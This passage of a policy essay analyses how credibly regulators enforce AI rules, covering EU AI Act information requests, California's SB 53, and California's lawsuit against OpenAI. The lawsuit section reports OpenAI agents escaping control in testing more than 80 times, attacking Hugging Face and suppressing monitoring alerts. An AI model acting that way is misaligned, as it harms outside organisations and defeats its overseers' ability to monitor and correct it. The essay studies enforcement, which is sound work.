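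The Commission's AI Office first used these powers within a month, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Lawyers give different dates for the requests: 24 August in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and 29 August in an article on Mondaq. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents model developers in their dealings with the office and 29 August was a Saturday.

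Model developers had to answer the requests, although the title "Simple request for information" makes a reply sound optional. Article 91 of the AI Act obliges them to reply, and a developer that ignores a request or sends a misleading answer risks the full 3 per cent fine. The Act does let a company ignore a simple request about an AI system, meaning a finished product built around a model.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security and outside testing, and its recipients included some of the most advanced developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the office's informal talks. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents.

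Asking questions is the office's mildest measure. If the answers don't satisfy it, the office can test a model itself, then demand changes, then restrict the model. Nobody outside the Commission knows which of these steps it is prepared to take. The lack of a large fine after four months is little evidence that the Commission won't punish anyone, because it is slow even when it intends to. It took 13 months to fine Apple and Meta after opening cases under its Digital Markets Act in 2024, and two years to fine the social network X under another law.

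The office is also small. Soares reports that at the end of July it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed hiring another 38 people if the 2027 budget allows. The second set of requests alone gives the compliance team about one company per person, and the team has plenty of other work. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That would be sensible for the reasons Kleiman gave, if the office is willing to punish the company at the top of its list.

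SaferAI and other groups had written to the Commission's leaders before August, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years, which gives the office until about February 2027. Reputation theory partly supports her, since developers would learn more from one lenient decision now than from many later ones. But a court might overturn a hasty fine, and developers would learn from that too. No court has yet interpreted these parts of the AI Act, so the office has good reason to prepare its first big case carefully.

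The office could act quickly on simpler violations in the meantime. A missing summary of training data is easy to prove, and fining the developer responsible would harm nobody else. Such a fine would show developers that the office punishes some violations, but it would be much weaker evidence that the Commission would fine a large American company over a disputed safety test.

(A developer can make wrongful punishment less likely by signing the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out ways to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others have signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. The code does not guarantee immunity, but the Commission has to take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine.)

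### American pressure on the Commission

Most developers the Commission might fine are American, and the US government objects to European fines on American technology companies. In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890m under the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The United States has also put pressure on individuals, and in December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the country.

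In the game between the regulator and the developer, punishment cost the regulator's public $200m. A trade dispute could cost Europeans far more, and the losses could fall on carmakers or farmers who have nothing to do with AI. A developer that expects the White House to defend it can therefore reasonably lower its estimate of q.

American pressure should not lower the estimated chance of a fine to zero, because the Commission fined Google in July even though Trump had threatened a trade investigation over an earlier fine. But the July fine was only about a fortieth of the maximum under the Digital Markets Act, which is 10 per cent of turnover, or about $40bn for Google's parent company. If the Commission applied the same fraction under the AI Act, the developer with revenue of $40bn would pay $30m instead of the maximum of $1.2bn. The $30m would be less than a third of the $100m gain from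 skipping a test. One fine for a different kind of offence is weak evidence about what the AI Office will do, but a developer's lawyers would be right to put the fine, F, well below the legal maximum.

### A rule that the developer writes

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes it as the first American law regulating developers of frontier models. A developer with revenue above $500m a year must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. SB 53 also requires developers to report certain serious incidents and forbids them to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties for violations.

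This arrangement saves officials from writing technical rules about models they don't understand well. But it lets each developer decide how strict its own rule is. Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test every model before release, and another promises only to consider it. If neither arranges any tests, only the first has broken the law. The threat is therefore strongest against the developers that promise most, which gives all of them a reason to promise less.

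A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can withdraw a burdensome promise instead of breaking it. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. That pledge was in a voluntary policy, separate from the framework that Anthropic publishes for California, so the change raised no question of a violation. But it suggests how a developer might treat a legally binding promise that held it back while its competitors went ahead.

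A developer can't excuse a past violation by rewriting its framework, and if it weakens the framework, the change is public and it has to defend the decision. SB 53 is useful because it makes it hard for developers to abandon their promises secretly, but it does little to make them keep those promises.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. As a precaution, it treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars and that the case might become the first test of the law.

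OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the model's safety report had clarified it. The disagreement was over whether a model needed safeguards against its own misbehaviour whenever it was highly capable at hacking or, as OpenAI held, only if it could also work alone for long periods.

OpenAI wrote the sentence in dispute, and SB 53 doesn't settle how a court should interpret ambiguous wording. In contract law, judges often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, and a court might do the same here. If the court instead accepted a reasonable reading offered by the developer, vague promises, which are already easier to keep than precise ones, would also be safer.

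The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. That is normal practice and protects companies from damaging publicity over weak accusations. But other developers could not tell whether officials had examined and rejected the complaint, were building a case, or had ignored it. If they heard nothing more, many would probably have lowered their estimate of q.

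### California sues OpenAI

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, was more open about the Hugging Face attack. He announced a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates the subpoena to October, but both may be right, since the state says it served more than one. Bonta sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

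In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. According to the office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts incidents OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed attacks on other organisations.

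The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance law, which covers conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a whole community, such as polluting a river. IBTimes UK describes one claim under each. The title page does not cite SB 53, and the state has not made it a separate claim. SB 53 could still play a part in the unfair competition claim, because a business practice is "unlawful" under that law if it breaks almost any other law, but the state's case does not depend on it.

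SB 53 would have suited this case poorly. It addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that. The state could argue that the attack revealed a risk of something worse, but it would then have to prove both that risk and a breach of a framework that OpenAI wrote. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can compare what OpenAI told the public with what OpenAI did, and it need not prove intent to deceive.

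The older laws also offer better remedies. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its framework faces only a fine. In this suit, the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI surrender profits from the practices the state calls unsafe. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure test environments. If OpenAI disobeyed the order, the state would only have to prove the violation, which is much easier than proving that OpenAI's testing was unreasonable.

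The fine is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once for each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of revenue. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302m in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of a very large number of misleading communications. OpenAI has made far fewer statements about how it tests models, though a great many people may have read them. Until a judge decides how to count, nobody can say whether F is closer to $400,000 or several hundred million dollars.

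California had reasons not to sue. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366bn of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. When Attorney General Bonta agreed not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he announced, among other things, the company's commitment to stay in California. But voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, and he does not have to balance the budget, so he is a little like Rogoff's central banker, whose priorities differ from those of the rest of the government.

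The suit is the strongest evidence so far that an American authority will carry out its threats against a frontier developer. It is weaker evidence about developers whose violations stay hidden, because Bonta sued over an attack that had made headlines around the world. No court has ruled on the case yet, and Boeing's experience shows how much can change between an accusation and a judgment.

### OpenAI's reply

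The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its framework for identifying when AI agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said the company would keep working constructively with the attorney general.

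The first part of that reply matters for assurance. Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its models, but it was not a defendant in Bonta's suit. The state can answer that the OpenAI attack was much larger and that a regulator with limited staff cannot pursue every case at once. Starting with the worst case is better than choosing at random, if other developers understand that the state chose on that basis.

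A more serious difficulty is that the state built part of its case from OpenAI's own disclosures. These include the figure of 80 incidents and, according to the Associated Press, a report that OpenAI's agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a violator reports itself only if doing so leaves it no worse off than staying silent. A developer watching this case might conclude that it should look for fewer incidents, so that prosecutors have less to quote. That would be unfortunate, because outsiders would never have found some of these incidents.

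The state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, the state is seeking to punish concealment as well as disclosure. Bonta could make the distinction clearer by asking for much smaller penalties for incidents that OpenAI reported promptly. Otherwise developers will have to guess which he was punishing.

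The claims also leave a careful developer unsure what to do. According to IBTimes UK, the nuisance claim requires weighing the harm from unsafe testing against its social value, and a company can't predict how a judge will strike that balance. The order the state wants would at least specify which safeguards OpenAI must have, and other developers could copy them.

### Private plaintiffs

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits brought a broader case under the same Unfair Competition Law. They are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, and want a judge to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

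Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits can use this law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. This requirement has applied to private plaintiffs since 2004. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet it by showing that it diverted staff and resources to deal with the practice, so the nonprofits may qualify. Even then, they would need a judge willing to stop five of the world's largest AI developers because of what their models might do.

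The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's 10 November warning to investors that the harm from a catastrophic incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Anthropic is describing Shavell's judgment-proof problem, and its warning supports the argument for acting before a catastrophe.

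However, the suit does little as a threat. The nonprofits are asking for preventive action, in the sense used earlier. They want all five companies to stop whether or not they have been careful, so a developer gains nothing by taking more care. A developer that expected them to win might hurry to finish its next model before the suit succeeds.

### Other states and Washington

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, calls this the first such suit by a state. The suit concerns harm to ChatGPT users, including children. PPC Land lists ten counts, several under Florida's consumer law, which allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT.

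A developer therefore faces many possible enforcers. If ten states each had a 10 per cent chance of suing over a violation that had become public, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one sued would be 65 per cent. The true figure could be lower or higher because attorneys general watch one another, but a company that has won over one of them still has to worry about the rest. They also come from both parties, as Uthmeier is a Republican and Bonta a Democrat. The drawback of having many enforcers is that a settlement with one state does not protect the company from the others.

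New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones. The governor signed it only after legislators agreed to cut these to $1m and $3m. Nobody can yet have broken the Act, so developers have no enforcement record from which to estimate q. They know only that the state has already lowered F. Illinois legislators have also taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

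The federal government has mostly tried to restrain the states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. Companies can also challenge these laws, as xAI has done in California, Colorado and Minnesota. A developer planning a two-year project has to consider that SB 53 might not survive that long. General laws against deception and nuisance are much harder to remove because they apply to every business, which may be another reason for Bonta to rely on them.

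Congress has no comparable threat. Soares mentions a proposal that would require developers to be able to shut down their models in an emergency, but the executive cannot enforce a bill until it becomes law. For now, the proposal's main effect is that companies accept voluntary measures to make a law less likely, as Segerson and Miceli described.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 may be an example of an agreement with no credible threat behind it. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, but they can leave or ignore the accord without penalty.

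The accord could gain some force indirectly. California is suing OpenAI partly for telling the public it had safeguards that the state says it lacked. A company that announced an independent audit under the accord and then quietly skipped it could face a similar claim. The attorney general would then be enforcing a promise to the president that carried no penalty of its own. But this again gives companies a reason to keep their announcements vague.

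### Taking a model off the market

The most severe penalty available to the Commission is to restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Suppose the developer with revenue of $40bn earns a fifth of it in the EU. A year's exclusion would cost it $8bn in sales, nearly seven times the maximum fine. It should therefore worry about exclusion as much as about the full fine even if exclusion is only about a seventh as likely. (This overstates its loss somewhat, because it would save the cost of serving those customers.)

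The Commission has strong reasons not to order a model off the market. European companies that had built products on the model would have to replace it quickly, and some of them might fail. The American government would probably respond more angrily than it does to fines. The developer could also ask the EU's General Court to suspend the order during an appeal. The harm to bystanders grows as more businesses depend on the model, so the most successful developers have the least to fear, as HSBC had less to fear than a small bank.

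Regulators have nonetheless removed a leading AI product from a market before. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Four weeks later, OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information about their data and adding an age check. The authority got much of what it wanted even though it controlled access to only one country's market. But ChatGPT was four months old then, and few businesses probably relied on it. An order against a model that ran customer service for half the banks in Europe would disrupt far more businesses, so a threat to issue one would probably be less credible.

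Exclusion for a year is thus probably the least likely of the Commission's penalties, and a short or partial restriction is more credible. The most credible restriction would apply to a model that the developer has not yet released, because customers would keep the older models they already use and lose little. If the new model would raise European revenue by 10 per cent, each month of delay would cost the developer about $67m, so two months would cost more than the $100m it could gain by skipping a test. The AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before a release, but they have to notify the Commission of a very large training run within two weeks, so the Commission can start asking questions before the product exists.

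None of this applies to a model that a developer never intends to sell. The AI Act deals mainly with models that companies put on the European market, but an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The Commission could hold back one product to force a company to change how it tests another, but linking the two in this way would weaken assurance. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally, but its maximum fine equals 13 minutes' revenue. The order that California is seeking against OpenAI would apply directly to testing inside the company, if a judge grants it.
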